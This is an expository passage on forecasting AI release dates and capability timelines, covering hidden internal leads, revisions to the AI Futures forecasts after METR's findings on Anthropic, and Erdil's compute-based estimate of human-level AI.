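An absence of new releases or results is weaker evidence of slow progress when it has another explanation. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models, so a winter without one would be weak evidence about its engineering progress. A lack of measurements can also look like a lack of progress. Lifland and Jurkovic moved their forecast slightly later because METR had reported no new record on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, in the first quarter of 2025. That adjustment was reasonable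 only to the extent that METR would have tested a better model and reported the result.

News about a single stage improves the forecast more than several months without news. Suppose Anthropic confirmed that pretraining had ended on 1 July 2027. Only the last two stages would remain, and if they are independent, the middle 80% of release dates would run from September 2027 to April 2028, an interval of seven months instead of ten.

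### How published models treat hidden progress

Forecasts of AI capabilities face the same problem, because outsiders mostly measure public models while companies may have better ones. Lifland and Jurkovic forecast the arrival of the first superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task its company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. They estimated a date from public models, then subtracted an allowance for how far ahead internal models are. The allowance follows a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of large values, and its 80% interval runs from 0.25 to 6 months. The median is the geometric mean of those bounds, √(0.25 × 6) ≈ 1.2 months. The long tail raises the average to about 2.6 months.

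Events in 2026 fit that range. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview 1.4 months before selected partners, and the public waited about 3.5 months for a comparable model. But the allowance made little difference to the forecast. In one of the two methods, Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was August 2027, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039, so an error of a few months in the hidden lead hardly matters. That error could be most of the uncertainty in a forecast of the next release date.

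The authors also misjudged how this lead changes over time. They reported a rumour that OpenAI had released GPT-4 seven months after pretraining, whereas xAI had released Grok 3 after one month. They took the shrinking wait as a reason to expect progress to speed up. A computational physicist who examined the forecast pointed out that the shrinking wait implied the opposite. If two models come out 12 months apart, and the wait falls from seven months to one, their pretraining finished 12 + 7 − 1 = 18 months apart. Release dates therefore make progress look faster than it was. The physicist added that the models had probably improved during the wait, so even the corrected dates are rough. The authors agreed to remove the argument but kept their main conclusions.

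Their successor to this forecast, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), simulates the work inside a company in more detail. It starts from METR's time-horizon trend but does not assume the trend will continue at the same speed. Growth in computing power and staff may slow down, while AI that helps with research may speed up progress. The forecasters run many simulations with different settings, then adjust the result by judgement. Lifland moved his median for the full automation of coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown flaws in the model and a possible shortage of data.

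In 2026 the group began to use more evidence from inside companies. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* added a method based on how much AI speeds up the companies' own programmers. The group preferred this to time horizons because nobody knows what time horizon, if any, would mean that AI had fully automated coding. A speed-up inside a company can also reflect unreleased models, which tests of public models miss.

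METR's findings about Anthropic then contradicted the model. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November 2026. They then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, as in the update on silence. In these, the median date for an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

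The dates from the filtered simulations deserve some caution. Out of 10,000 simulations, a filter with a 4% pass rate keeps 400, all of which started from assumptions that were unusual under the model. The observation might mean that one of those unusual futures is happening, or that the model's structure is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for an explanation but reached no firm conclusion. The release forecast needs the same check. If Anthropic released the new model in March 2027, which is impossible in the example, the right response would be to rebuild the ranges.

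None of these capability dates can replace the release forecast, because they refer to when a company has a capability internally and are based on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows development.

### Reasoning from difficulty and resources

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Ege Erdil (2025), then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued that extrapolation is the wrong tool for some of the most important questions. He accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict progress on tasks that AI can already do at a basic level, but there is no trend to extend for tasks that AI cannot do at all. He recommends estimating the difficulty of those tasks from the computation and data they need, using the human brain as evidence of what is sufficient.

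A forecast that extrapolates from AI's current abilities can miss new ones. A 2016 article by the AI researcher Andrew Ng included a table of important things AI could do, but it left out programming, mathematics, answering questions and generating images. Someone who expected only the abilities in the table to improve would have overlooked most of what mattered by 2025.

Erdil makes the same criticism of a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to raise US output by only about 0.7% over ten years. The estimate assumed that language models could affect 20% of work, and that automation would be profitable for 23% of that work and cut its costs by about 15%. That means automating 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of all work. A 15% cost cut raises productivity there by 1/0.85 − 1 = 17.6%, so the total gain is about 0.8%. Erdil finds this reasonable for a slightly better version of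 existing AI, but objects that it leaves out everything AI might learn to do within ten years.

His own estimate starts from the brain's computation, which he puts at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 10²⁴ over the first 30 years of life. AI companies already have that much computing power and, for most tasks, enough data, but they lack learning methods as good as the brain's. Evolution used at most 10⁴⁵ operations to find those methods, based on a very generous physical limit. AI developers had used perhaps 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ in total by early 2025.

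Erdil assumes that the amount of computation needed to find good enough methods is equally likely to fall within each of the 15 tenfold steps from 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁵. He expected total computation to grow about a thousandfold by the end of the decade, which covers three of those steps, so the chance of finding them by then is 3/15 = 20%. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, giving a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He then argues that the true figure should be significantly higher because developers, unlike evolution, can make up for worse methods with more computation.

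The weakness is the starting assumption. If the upper limit were 10⁴⁰ instead of 10⁴⁵, the same calculation would give 3/10 = 30% before the halving. Past estimates based on the brain also varied a lot. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. It still considers the approach's record surprisingly good, since early users such as Moravec and Ray Kurzweil probably did better than most people of their time. But it favors extrapolating test scores, because much more data exist now than in 1999.

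For the release date of Anthropic's next model, past timing should carry more weight. The model will go through steps that companies have completed many times, and the difficulty of matching a human brain has almost no bearing on whether it comes out in July or November. Resource estimates can still help predict how long a single stage will take. If an outsider learned that the pretraining run needed 5 × 10²⁷ operations and that Anthropic had 500,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, they could calculate that pretraining would take 5 × 10²⁷/(5 × 10²⁰) = 10⁷ seconds, or 116 days. That would be far better evidence of the length of pretraining than a range of two to eight months taken from other projects.

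Forecasters should give more weight to difficulty and resources than to release timing when the question concerns an ability that no current model has, when the date is more than a few years away, or when a known shortage of chips or power will make the next step unlike the previous ones. For example, release dates can help estimate how soon another Claude will arrive, but not when AI will first be able to do a job that every existing model fails at.
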